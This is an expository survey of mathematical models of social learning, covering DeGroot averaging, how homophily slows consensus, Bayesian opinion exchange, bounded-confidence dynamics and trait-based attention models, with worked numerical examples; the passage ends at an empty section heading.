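# Homophily, segregation and lasting disagreement in models of social learning

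## How averaging over a network produces agreement

Social learning is the process by which people form opinions partly from the opinions and choices of others. Sociologists and psychologists began to describe it mathematically in the 1950s, and economists, physicists, computer scientists and engineers have since joined them. These researchers usually treat a population as a network of people who talk to one another, and work out what those people believe after talking for a long time.

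In most of the models, everyone ends up believing the same thing. Golub and Sadler (2016) called long-run consensus "a central finding throughout this literature" in their review, *Learning in Social Networks*, but admitted some discomfort about it because people often go on disagreeing, even about matters of fact. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) quote the remark in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* to support their own theory of disagreement. Researchers have been looking since the 1960s for a realistic model in which opinions stay apart, a problem known as "Abelson's diversity puzzle" or "community cleavage", as Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues (2020) recount in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks*.

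Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with, or listen more to, people similar to themselves. It leads to segregation, a pattern in which most links or most attention stay inside groups. In the standard model, even segregated groups come to agree, unless no influence at all crosses between them.

### The averaging rule

In the simplest version, an opinion is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person gives to some event. The network records who pays attention to whom, and attention need not be mutual. In the weight matrix T, a square table of numbers, the entry Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j. People may give some of their attention to their own current opinion, and each row adds up to 1. Segregation shows up as large entries within groups and small ones between them.

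People start out with evidence. A private signal is evidence that only one person sees, such as a doctor's experience with her own patients. A public signal is evidence that everyone sees, such as a published trial. In the basic model each person's first opinion reflects a private signal, and after that nothing new arrives from outside. People only talk. If p(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, the next round's opinions are

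p(t+1) = T p(t).

Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions she listened to in the previous round. The psychologist John French proposed a version with equal weights in 1956, the graph theorist Frank Harary studied when it leads to unanimity, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave the general form in 1974. Economists call this rule the DeGroot rule, or naive learning.

Repeated averaging is called "naive" even though a single round can be statistically sound. Golub and Jackson (2010) explain why in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, using an argument from earlier work by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel. If the signals are independent and their errors follow a normal distribution, the best way to combine them is an average that weights each signal by its precision, the inverse of its variance. By the second round, the opinions a person hears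 already reflect one another, and perhaps her own, but she keeps the same weights as if everything she heard were new information.

### Why the opinions meet

Two conditions together guarantee consensus. The network must be strongly connected, so that each person can influence every other, directly or through others. It must also be aperiodic, which means that the lengths of its loops of attention have no common divisor larger than 1. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to her own opinion. Golub and Jackson state the classical result that opinions in a strongly connected network converge from every possible starting point if and only if the network is aperiodic, and that they then converge to a single value.

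An average can never lie above the highest of the numbers that go into it or below the lowest, so the highest opinion in the population cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Under the two conditions, there is also some number of rounds k after which everyone's opinion gives a weight of at least some small ε to everyone's starting opinion. After k rounds, the highest opinion has therefore fallen by at least a fraction ε of the original gap between highest and lowest, and the lowest has risen by at least the same fraction. The gap is now at most 1 − 2ε times its original size. Every further k rounds shrink it by at least that factor, so it tends to zero.

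This argument holds even when ε is very small. Two groups whose members give 99.9 percent of their attention to their own side will still converge on a single opinion, as long as some attention crosses between the groups, even in only one direction. Ravazzi and colleagues note that if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, consensus follows whenever at least one person influences all the others, directly or through a chain. If the groups are completely segregated, each reaches its own consensus and nothing brings the two together. Weaker homophily, as captured by a measure called spectral homophily, affects how long agreement takes but not whether it happens.

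The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed. In *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, Mudekereza (2025) let the network change at random over time and found that the changes can help sparse networks reach consensus, but can slow learning or lead to lasting disagreement in well-connected ones.

### Influence weights, with two people

The theorem also fixes the value on which people agree. It is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the share that belongs to person i's starting opinion, sᵢ, is her influence weight. To find the weights, note that it makes no difference to the final consensus whether one counts from the opinions at the start or from those one round later. The weights therefore have to satisfy s = sT, which written out for one person is

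sᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼTⱼᵢ.

A person's influence is the sum of the influences of those who listen to her, each multiplied by the attention they give her. The vector of influences, s, is therefore a left eigenvector of T, the matrix of attention weights. Golub (2025) points out in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that a person with few listeners can still be very influential, since a single link from somebody central may be enough.

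Suppose that, in a network of two people, A puts weight 0.8 on her own opinion and 0.2 on B's, while B puts 0.6 on his own and 0.4 on A's. Their influence weights, a for A and b for B, must satisfy a = 0.8a + 0.4b, so a is twice b. Since the influence weights add up to 1, a is 2/3 and b is 1/3. A has twice as much influence because she puts half as much weight on B's opinion as he puts on hers.

Suppose A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.3. After one round A is at 0.78 and B at 0.54, and after two rounds they are at about 0.73 and 0.64. The gap between them goes from 0.6 to 0.24 to 0.096, so each round multiplies it by 0.4. This factor is the weight A puts on her own opinion minus the weight B puts on A's, 0.8 − 0.4. After five rounds the gap is about 0.006, and both are close to the consensus of 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

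In a three-person example from Golub and Jackson, the first person listens equally to the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Nobody gives any weight to their own opinion, yet they reach consensus, with influence weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If the third person switches to listening only to the first, every loop of attention has even length, so aperiodicity fails and opinions pass back and forth for ever.

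### Agreement is not accuracy

The assumptions so far don't guarantee that the consensus is correct. If everyone listens to only one person, and that person listens to nobody else, the whole population adopts that person's initial belief after one round.

Golub and Jackson asked when a large crowd of naive averagers reaches the truth. They assumed that there is a true value μ and that each starting opinion equals μ plus an independent error that is zero on average, with no one's signal becoming arbitrarily precise. As the population grows, everyone's final opinion converges on μ if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. As in the law of large numbers, independent errors cancel in a weighted average, provided that no single error keeps a fixed share of the weight.

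The condition is easiest to interpret in networks where attention is mutual and people weight all their contacts equally. A person's influence is then proportional to their number of contacts, so a crowd fails to learn the truth only if someone's share of all links does not shrink to zero as the population grows. For example, suppose everyone is linked to a single hub and has no other links, except that all people count themselves among their own contacts. The hub's influence weight stays above one third however many people join, so more than a third of the hub's error passes into the shared belief. In general networks, a small group can have the same effect if everybody listens to it, even through several intermediaries. Golub notes that nobody has yet found a condition on network structure that is both exact and easy to interpret.

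This result applies to very large crowds, and a small group can agree perfectly while still wasting information. If A's and B's signals are equally precise, the best estimate weights them equally and has half the variance of either signal alone. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the estimate has 5/9 of a single signal's variance. The loss is small here, but Golub and Jackson, citing DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, report that for any fixed population the consensus uses the information optimally only if the weights meet a knife-edge condition. Golub and Jackson also found that the speed of agreement is unrelated to whether the crowd gets the answer right.

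### What a perfect reasoner would do

The prediction of consensus might result from the crudeness of the averaging rule. The natural comparison is with a Bayesian learner, who draws every correct inference from what she observes, given her prior beliefs and her model of the world. She would notice when two friends are repeating the same rumour and count it only once.

But Bayesian learners usually agree as well. In the founding result, from 1976, the economist Robert Aumann showed that two Bayesians who start from the same prior must hold the same belief if their current beliefs are common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two Bayesians with the same prior can reach this agreement in finite time by announcing their beliefs back and forth.

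Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, summarise known results for a model in which each agent gets a private signal about a yes-or-no question and then, in each round, tells her neighbours which answer she now thinks more likely. If the network is strongly connected, all agents end up giving the same answer or become indifferent between the two. The best known bound on the time this takes for n agents is n × 2ⁿ rounds, which is 10,240 for ten people. In large networks where communication runs both ways, and under a mild condition on the signals, the shared answer is also almost certainly right. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, drew from this line of work the impression that "it takes a pathological model" for interacting Bayesians to keep disagreeing. Homophily does not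 change this much. Banerjee and Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, read the Bayesian literature as predicting consensus even where Republicans mostly talk to Republicans, provided that everyone is ultimately connected. The exceptions depend on what the agents know about their sources and about one another.

It is unclear whether people could reason like this. The first two rounds are easy. In round zero each neighbour's answer reveals that neighbour's signal, and in round one an agent adds her neighbours' evidence to her own. From round two on, the answers she hears depend on one another. Two of her neighbours may both have switched to "yes" because they listen to the same third person, or because they listen to her. To correct for this, she has to work out which combinations of private signals across the whole network could have produced everything she has heard. With n people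 and two possible signals each, there are 2ⁿ combinations before she rules any out.

Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) proved in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* that the Bayesian calculation is already NP-hard in round two, which means it is at least as hard as thousands of well-studied problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Their 2018 paper strengthened this to PSPACE-hard, a class thought to be harder still. Approximation is just as hard, even if the task is only to tell whether the correct belief is almost certainly "yes" or almost certainly "no". These are worst cases, and the calculation is tractable on some networks, such as those in which everyone also observes the people her neighbours observe. Still, the result is a good reason to take simple rules like averaging seriously as descriptions of how people form beliefs. Lasting disagreement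 remains a puzzle, because both averaging and ideal Bayesian reasoning predict agreement.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Much confusion in this field comes from using one name for every failure to agree. Two people whose opinions start at 0.9 and 0.3 can fail to agree in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | The gap goes to zero, but only after a long time | Each puts 0.99 on their own opinion and 0.01 on the other's; after ten rounds the gap is still 0.49 |
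| Persistent disagreement | Opinions stay apart however long people talk | Neither listens, and they remain at 0.9 and 0.3 |
| Polarization | Opinions move further apart, or settle in opposed camps | They drift to 1 and 0 |
| Endless fluctuation | Opinions never settle | Each adopts the other's last opinion, and they swap places every round |

Researchers cannot determine from a single survey whether opinions are converging slowly or disagreement will persist. They need to measure the gap in opinions at several dates, and even a shrinking gap may level off above zero.

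People can disagree persistently without being polarized. Two people who settle at 0.50 and 0.52, for example, disagree forever but are hardly polarized. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024), however, treats a failure to reach consensus as often a sign of polarization. Under pure averaging, the distance between the most extreme opinions can never grow, so evidence that it has grown counts against averaging in a way that evidence of mere disagreement does not. A growing gap between the average opinions of two groups is still compatible with pure averaging. These averages can separate for a while if one group moves toward a member at 0.9 and the other toward a member at 0.1, although nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme people were at the start.

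A person's opinion can keep fluctuating even if she isn't swapping opinions with someone else. If she repeatedly meets one of two acquaintances at random, one whose opinion is fixed at 0 and one whose opinion is fixed at 1, and each time moves halfway towards the opinion of the one she just met, her own opinion will never settle. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) study this kind of fluctuation together with disagreement in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*.

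A gap in opinion between two groups could have any of five explanations, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which is right. The most conservative is that the averaging model is correct and segregation only delays agreement. The second is bounded confidence, in which people average only with those whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of their own, so some links in the network carry no influence. Third, separate groups may herd, each copying the early choices of its own members until the two settle permanently on opposite answers. Fourth, everyone may keep giving some weight to their first opinion, as in the rule of Friedkin and Johnsen. Fifth, people may reason well from information that cannot settle the question, for instance because, as Jackson and colleagues argue, it has passed through too many people, with an unknown amount of distortion at each step.

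## The view that segregation only delays agreement

If segregation only delays agreement, two groups that seem stuck are still converging, but slowly, because little of what each group hears comes from the other. Golub and Jackson (2011) worked this out in detail in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*. One of their motivating cases is the factual question of whether Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In an October 2004 poll, 47 percent of Republicans but only 9 percent of Democrats believed it had. By March 2006 the figures had fallen only to 41 and 7 percent.

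### From people to groups

Golub and Jackson divide the population into groups, which they call types. Any combination of traits can define a type, for example eighteen-year-old women who live in a certain neighbourhood and don't smoke. Each possible tie between two people forms independently, with a probability that depends only on their types. The result is a multi-type random network. Ties run both ways, and people give equal weight to all their contacts.

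The islands model is the simplest version. It has m groups of equal size. Two people in the same group have a tie with probability p_s, and two people in different groups have one with probability p_d, which is no larger than p_s. Islands homophily is

h = (p_s − p_d) / (p_s + (m − 1)p_d).

The homophily measure h is 0 if people ignore group membership when they form ties, and 1 if no tie crosses between groups. With two groups, h is the share of a person's contacts who belong to her own group minus the share who belong to the other.

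### Why each round shrinks the gap by a factor of h

In a large network, each person hears from many others, so individual errors mostly cancel, and members of the same group hear nearly the same mix of groups. Golub and Jackson prove that after a single round almost all the remaining differences are between groups. From then on, one representative per group is enough to track the whole population.

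Measure each group's opinion by its distance from the average of all groups, so that the distances add up to zero. Let a be the weight that people give to their own group and b the weight that they give to each other group. If group 1 is at distance x, the distances of the other groups add up to −x, so one round later group 1 is at

ax + b(−x) = (a − b)x = hx.

The same is true of every group, so each round multiplies every difference between groups by h. A pattern of opinions that averaging only rescales is an eigenvector of the weight matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Averaging changes nothing when all groups agree, so agreement has the eigenvalue 1. Every pattern of differences between islands has the eigenvalue h, so h is the second-largest eigenvalue. For groups of unequal size and irregular patterns of contact, Golub and Jackson define spectral homophily as the second-largest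 eigenvalue of the table showing what share of its contacts each group has with each of the others. In the islands model, spectral homophily therefore equals islands homophily.

For two groups of equal size, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Contacts inside own group | Factor per round (h) | Rounds until the gap is 1% of its first size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 21 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 228 |
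| 99.9% | 0.998 | about 2,300 |
| 100% | 1 | never |

Moderate segregation hardly affects how long agreement takes. Once segregation is high, cutting the remaining contact between groups to a tenth makes agreement take about ten times as long. Homophily can preserve a gap between the groups' average opinions, but it can't create one by itself if both groups start with the same average.

The main theorem covers the worst case, the starting opinions that take longest to converge. For n people, the time to consensus is within a factor of about two of log n / log(1/h), provided that the network is large, everyone has enough contacts to keep it connected, and no group's share of the population shrinks toward zero as the population grows. With h at 0.8, the formula gives 41 rounds for 10,000 people and 62 for a million. The time grows with the population only because Golub and Jackson set a stricter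 standard of agreement for larger populations, strict enough that a single person's influence matters. Under a fixed standard, population size makes almost no difference to the time.

The formula doesn't include the number of ties per person. Someone with ten contacts, nine of them in her own group, hears the same mix as someone with twenty contacts, eighteen of them in her own group. Multiplying every link probability by the same number therefore doesn't change the speed of agreement in large networks, but adding ties only inside groups raises h and slows agreement. Golub and Jackson contrast this with work by Manuel Mueller-Frank on Bayesian learners, for whom extra ties can only reduce the variety of outcomes. Observing how disagreement changes when people gain friends in their own group could help distinguish averaging from Bayesian learning, although Golub and Jackson call the comparison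 somewhat heuristic.

The delay comes from the pattern of ties, regardless of who the people are. In *Network Structure and the Speed of Learning* (2011), Golub and Jackson imagine shuffling labels such as race among the members of a segregated network. People would no longer have ties mainly to others like themselves, but the network would still be split in the same way, and averaging on it would be just as slow. They therefore measure segregation from the ties alone. If everyone has the same number of contacts, one can divide the network into any two halves and take the number of ties within the halves minus the number between them, as a share of all ties. The second-largest eigenvalue is at least that large, so finding one division with few ties across it is enough to show that agreement will be slow in the worst case.

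### News travels faster than agreement

Averaging is slow in a segregated network because people hear few opinions from outside their group and many from inside it, so the outside opinions have little effect on the average. Golub and Jackson compare averaging with direct contagion, in which people pass on whatever reaches them to all their contacts. A rumour can spread this way because hearing it once is enough, and the time it takes to reach everybody depends on the shortest paths through the network.

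If everyone has d contacts, k steps reach about dᵏ people, so reaching n people takes about log n / log d steps. Reaching 10,000 people takes four steps if each person has ten contacts and two if each has a hundred. Homophily barely changes these figures in large networks, as long as ties between groups are not vanishingly rare. It puts more ties inside groups and fewer between them, and the two effects on average distance balance out.

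Two groups can therefore hear of the same event almost at once and still need hundreds of rounds to agree on what it means. Golub and Jackson cite a suggestion by Tanya Rosenblat and Markus Mobius that new technology may give people more ties while also making it easier to choose contacts like themselves. If so, agreement would take longer even as news travelled faster.

### A vote taken too early

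Delay can do harm even if the population will certainly reach the right answer. Golub and Jackson show this for a society where everyone wants to vote for the better of two policies, but a majority group happens to hold misleading evidence.

Suppose the majority makes up 60 percent of the population. Evidence for the better policy has reached 40 percent of the majority and 77.5 percent of the minority, while everyone else has evidence for the worse one. So 55 percent of the population has correct evidence, and the better policy wins if people vote before they talk. Now suppose they talk first, and 96 percent of the majority's contacts and 94 percent of the minority's are inside their own group, which gives a spectral homophily of 0.9. After one round, the majority's average estimate of the probability that the better policy is better is about 0.42. Nearly all of the majority then vote for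 the worse policy, and it wins.

Evidence from the minority keeps crossing over, and the majority's opinion passes one half in round 11. With h at 0.98, that takes until round 55. With no homophily, the vote is right after a single round. In general the number of rounds is

log((p − ½)/(p − μ)) / log h,

where p is the share of correct signals in the whole population and μ is their share in the majority. A little talk is worse here than none, because it gathers up the evidence within each group long before it does so across groups.

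### A check against school friendships

Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?*, tested the theory on real friendship networks among American high school students, which are messier than random networks. A national study had asked the students in 1994–95 to name up to five male and five female friends. Golub and Jackson used 82 school networks with 48,065 students and grouped the students by grade, sex and race. They simulated averaging on each network, looked for the starting opinions that would take longest to converge, and compared the speed of convergence from those opinions with the school's spectral homophily.

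Homophily accounted for 52.5 percent of the variation in speed between schools. Even the islands formula, with students grouped only by grade, accounted for 25 percent, which is a good result for such a crude description of who befriends whom.

The fit was weaker in other respects. Golub and Jackson converted each school's consensus time into an implied factor per round, which should roughly equal the school's homophily. A fitted line should then have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but the intercept was 0.56 and the slope 0.43. For a school with a measured homophily of 0.5, the line gives a factor of about 0.78 per round, so agreement is much slower than the formula implies. Golub and Jackson suggest that students also sort themselves by traits missing from the data, such as interests and family background. They also dropped the two schools where delay would look most like permanent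 disagreement, because consensus there took several thousand rounds, too many to compute precisely.

The exercise tests whether a few traits can summarise a network. It gives no evidence that students form opinions by averaging, because the opinions were simulated.

### The last disagreement to fade

Averaging also affects what people disagree about towards the end. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the naive averager's failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. They show that it makes people's opinions on many separate issues converge to a single "left-right" spectrum. Knowing where someone stands on one issue is then enough to predict where she stands on the others.

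This follows from the second eigenvector of the weight matrix. If people listen to the same contacts on every issue, the same matrix updates their opinions on all issues. In networks with two-way ties, any starting pattern of opinions is a sum of eigenvectors, and each is multiplied by its own eigenvalue in every round. Among the patterns of disagreement, the one with the second-largest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly, so after enough rounds it accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement. Each person's entry in that eigenvector is her position on the spectrum. Issues then differ only in how far apart the ends are and which end is in favour.

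Suppose three groups of equal size form a chain. Groups A and C each give 90 percent of their attention to themselves and 10 percent to B, while B gives 80 percent to itself and 10 percent to each of the others. If A and C differ and B is halfway between them, the disagreement shrinks to 90 percent of its size each round. If A and C agree and B differs from both, it shrinks to 70 percent.

| | A | B | C |
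|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, at the start | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Issue 1, after ten rounds | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Issue 2, at the start | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Issue 2, after ten rounds | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

B starts out close to C on issue 1 and has the highest opinion on issue 2. After ten rounds it is in the middle on both. A single dimension comes to dominate the differences in opinion only if one divide is deeper than the rest. In the islands model with three or more groups, all differences shrink at the same rate, so no single dimension dominates.

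Louis, Troumpounis and Tsakas (2023), in *Communication and the emergence of a unidimensional world*, confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people updated their opinions on a fixed network. Their experiments and simulations also suggest that one-dimensional opinions are common when the network changes over time. But Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, found that political opinions were far from one-dimensional in a large survey dataset from France just before a presidential election.

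The French result counts against the view that French voters were in the last stage of a slow convergence. It doesn't refute averaging, because the prediction concerns the disagreement that remains after a lot of talk, and new issues keep coming up. Finding a single left-right dimension would not have settled the matter either, since parties can also produce one by bundling issues together.

### When delay amounts to lasting disagreement

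The theory measures time in rounds but does not specify how long a round lasts. 228 rounds take less than eight months if people revise their opinions daily, but 19 years if they revise them monthly. After 19 years, many of the people and most of the questions will have changed.

The Iraq polls give a rough idea of what the delay view requires. The gap between the parties fell from 38 points to 34 in 17 months. If one treats the percentages as average opinions and a round as a month, h must have been about 0.993, which for two groups of equal size means that 99.7 percent of contacts were inside the party. If sampling error hid a fall of ten points, the figure would still be about 99 percent, and shorter rounds would raise it. It is hard to believe that Republicans and Democrats were so isolated from each other. Averaging should also have pulled the Democrats' figure up towards the Republicans',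 but it fell by two points, which may be noise.

A small change to the model makes disagreement permanent. If the two groups follow different news, which adds a difference δ to the gap between them in every round, the gap settles at δ/(1 − h), where averaging removes as much as the news adds. If δ is 0.01, the gap settles at about 0.01 with 60 percent of contacts inside the group, at 0.05 with 90 percent, and at 0.5 with 99 percent. Segregation now determines the size of the permanent gap, although the assumptions about how people listen to one another have not changed.

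Repeated surveys could distinguish these cases. If segregation only delays agreement, the gap after t rounds is hᵗ times its original size, so its logarithm falls along a straight line instead of levelling off. Golub and Jackson point out that a regression on several surveys would recover both the homophily h and the original gap. Researchers could then compare that estimate of h with one from data on who talks to whom. When they wrote, Golub and Jackson knew of no empirical study that had examined in detail whether segregation slows consensus.

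### What fixed and equal weights leave out

In the multi-type network, everyone gives the same weight to all their contacts. Real people may give less weight to a source from the other side. If someone has 60 percent of her contacts in her own group and gives each outsider a tenth of the weight she gives an insider, her own group in effect receives 94 percent of the weight. If both groups behave like this, the gap between them takes 35 rounds instead of 3 to fall to 1 percent of its initial size. A population can therefore look much better integrated in data on contacts than it is. Golub and Jackson conjecture, but do not prove, that their results would still hold with unequal weights if the group-level matrix included those weights.

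Some reactions don't fit into the matrix. Golub and Jackson mention that a liberal who reads conservative media might move further to the left, which would require a negative weight.

Golub and Jackson also assume that people's groups do not depend on their opinions, so nobody in the model drops a friend or stops trusting a newspaper because of a disagreement. If people do cut ties over large disagreements, they can lose the contact that would have brought their opinions together, and eventual consensus is no longer guaranteed.

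## The view that people stop listening to those who differ

Disagreement can itself weaken people's influence on one another. Models of this effect range from milder ones, in which people ignore opinions far from their own, to stronger ones, in which people move away from whatever the other side believes.

### Bounded confidence

In 2002 Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a version of bounded confidence in which everyone updates at once:

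xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε.

Each person includes her own opinion in the average and ignores any opinion further from hers than ε, the confidence distance. In the version that Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000, people meet two at a time. If their opinions are within ε of each other, each moves the same fraction of the way towards the other, and otherwise neither moves. In both versions, a large ε leads to consensus, while a small one can leave separate clusters of opinion.

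Take seven people who all update at once, with a confidence distance of 0.25.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After round 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After round 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At the start the moderate, at 0.45, can hear the people at 0.2 and 0.7, who are each exactly 0.25 away. Their opinions average 0.45, so she stays where she is. The person at 0.2 hears the moderate but also the people at 0 and 0.1, and moves to the average of the four opinions, 0.1875. That is 0.2625 from the moderate, just out of range. The same happens on the other side, so after one round the moderate can no longer hear either of them. After the second round the three groups are too far apart to hear one another, and no opinion changes again.

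A slightly larger confidence distance reverses the outcome. At 0.3, the moderate still listens to both neighbours after the first round and gradually draws in the people beyond them, and all seven agree on 0.45 after seven rounds. Under Deffuant's rule, the order of meetings also matters. If the moderate first meets the person at 0.2 and they settle halfway, at 0.325, she will now listen to the person at 0.1 but no longer to the one at 0.7.

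*On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) summarises the known result that, if everyone in Hegselmann and Krause's process has the same confidence distance ε, opinions stop changing after finitely many rounds, and any two people then either agree exactly or differ by more than ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a confidence distance of 0.25 therefore leaves at most four camps. If people have different confidence distances, their opinions may never settle, as the title of *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (2026) states.

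### Noise that dissolves the camps

The camps stay apart because influence drops to exactly zero beyond the confidence distance. In *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Su, Chen and Hong (2015) added a small random shock to each person's opinion in every round, to represent free will or outside news. They proved that, whatever the starting opinions, everyone's opinions come within the confidence distance of one another in finite time and stay there if the shocks are independent, push in both directions and never exceed half that distance.

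Once all opinions are within ε of each other, everyone hears everyone and computes the same average. Even if shocks of at most ε/2 then push two people in opposite directions, they end up at most ε apart, so the group can't split again. To show that the group reaches this state, Su and colleagues note that in any round there is some chance that the shocks push everyone in the lower half of the range up and everyone in the upper half down. A long enough run of such rounds brings all opinions within ε of each other, and with unlimited time such a run is certain to occur.

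Disagreement under bounded confidence is therefore fragile, because an arbitrarily small amount of noise eventually ends it, though this may take a long time. For the seven people above, with shocks of 0.05 up or down at equal odds, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 2⁶³ chance that the disagreement ends in each block of nine rounds. The true chance should be much higher, since the outer camps are only 0.07 outside the moderate's range. In a simulation with 20 people and a confidence distance of 0.2, shocks of up to a tenth of that distance merged three camps into one. With noise, bounded confidence becomes another theory of why agreement is delayed, and the length of the delay depends on the size of the shocks.

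Su and colleagues suggest that deliberately injecting noise could reduce disagreement in a society. But their proof shows that the shared opinion keeps drifting after the merger, and each person's opinion hits both ends of the scale infinitely often. Too much noise also prevents lasting agreement. If shocks larger than ε/2 can occur in both directions, and ε is at most a third of the scale, the group keeps breaking apart.

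### When homophily helps

In *The Role of Homophily in the Emergence of Opinion Controversies*, Gargiulo and Gandica (2017) simulated networks in which each newcomer prefers to link to people who have many ties and a similar outlook. They then ran Deffuant's bounded-confidence rule, under which people ignore distant opinions, on the finished network. A stronger preference for similar people helped the population reach consensus, even though it split the network into more distinct communities.

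Gargiulo and Gandica attribute this to the interaction between discussion within communities and discussion across them. It is probably partly because people aren't influenced by anyone outside their confidence distance, and homophily creates more ties between people close enough in opinion to influence each other. Communities with similar opinions can then gradually draw each other closer.

Homophily helped people agree when they only talked to one another, but it also helped dissenters unite against a media outlet that promoted one opinion. Earlier simulations on networks without homophily had shown that heavy propaganda leaves one large cluster around the outlet's opinion and many scattered dissenters. In homophilous networks, the dissenters formed a second strong cluster, and such clusters also appeared at lower levels of propaganda.

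### Attention that follows the widest gap

Bounded confidence does not depend on who people are. Melguizo (2017), in *Homophily and the Persistence of Disagreement*, starts from fixed traits that a person either has or lacks, such as being female. Part of her motivation is that in 1987, 80 percent of Black Americans but only 55 percent of white Americans agreed that the government should guarantee every citizen enough to eat and a place to sleep, and these percentages barely changed for around 25 years.

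In her model, people pay attention to those who share a trait with them, or who lack it as they do. The more a trait divides opinion, the more attention it attracts. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the average opinion of people with trait i and the average opinion of people without it. The share of attention that people give to others on the basis of trait i is

λᵢ = Δᵢ / (sum of all the gaps).

Melguizo's example has two traits and so four types of people. On a scale from −1 to 1, people with both traits start at 0.8, those with only the first at 0.2, those with only the second at −0.05, and those with neither at −0.95. People with the first trait average 0.5 and people without it −0.5, a gap of 1. For the second trait the averages are 0.375 and −0.375, a gap of 0.75. In proportion to these gaps, everyone bases 4/7 of their attention on the first trait and 3/7 on the second, and two people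 who differ on both traits ignore each other.

A person's new opinion is λ₁ times the average opinion on her side of the first divide, plus λ₂ times the average opinion on her side of the second. Now take the average of these new opinions over everyone with the first trait. Half of them have the second trait and half lack it, so the λ₂ part comes to λ₂ times the average of the whole population. It comes to the same amount for people without the first trait, and cancels when one subtracts one group's average from the other's. What remains is

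Δ₁(t+1) = λ₁Δ₁(t) = Δ₁² / (Δ₁ + Δ₂),

and likewise Δ₂(t+1) = Δ₂² / (Δ₁ + Δ₂). Dividing the second gap by the first shows that their ratio squares in every round. Subtracting the second from the first gives (Δ₁² − Δ₂²) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂) = Δ₁ − Δ₂, so their difference never changes.

| Round | First gap | Second gap | Ratio | Attention within one's own side of the first divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 79% |
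| 1 | 0.571 | 0.321 | 0.563 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.116 | 0.316 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 99.5% |

The ratio starts at 0.75 and is squared repeatedly, so it goes to zero and the second gap vanishes. The difference stays at 0.25, so the first gap settles there. People with the first trait end at 0.125 and people without it at −0.125, and neither side listens to the other any more.

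Melguizo proves that, for any number of traits, disagreement lasts if and only if one trait starts with a strictly wider gap than all the others. If two traits tie for the widest gap, everyone ends up agreeing. An exact tie is unlikely, so lasting disagreement is the normal outcome.

The share λ₁ equals the attention people give to their own side of the first divide minus the attention they give to the other side, which is how Golub and Jackson's h works for two equal groups. With fixed weights, an h below 1 eventually removes the gap, but here h rises towards 1 as the gap shrinks. Melguizo also covers other rules for how attention responds to gaps. If γₜ is the share of attention based on the first trait in round t, the gap after many rounds is the starting gap multiplied by γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on. Disagreement lasts if and only if γₜ approaches 1 fast enough to keep this product above zero,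 or equivalently if the sum of the logarithms of γₜ is finite. Shares of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on rise too slowly, and the product goes to zero. With shares of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, half of the starting gap remains. If attention stops shifting at any level short of complete segregation, consensus returns.

The model explains why disagreement might end up following a single trait, but it fits the 1987 figures less easily. With two traits, the share of the widest gap that survives is 1 − Δ₂/Δ₁, which is only a quarter in the example. A gap of 25 points could stay constant for 25 years only if race already divided opinion on the question far more than any other trait, or if most of the shrinking was over by 1987. The model also assumes that there are equal numbers of every type and that people know which trait divides opinion most.

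Which trait ends up dividing people can depend on chance. When Melguizo made the starting opinions partly random, people could end up divided by either trait, with probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 percent in one example. Melguizo's follow-up paper, *Disagreement in a Naive Model of Attitude Formation* (2020), found that disagreement is larger and sets in faster if people differ in how homophilous they are.

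### Links that need support

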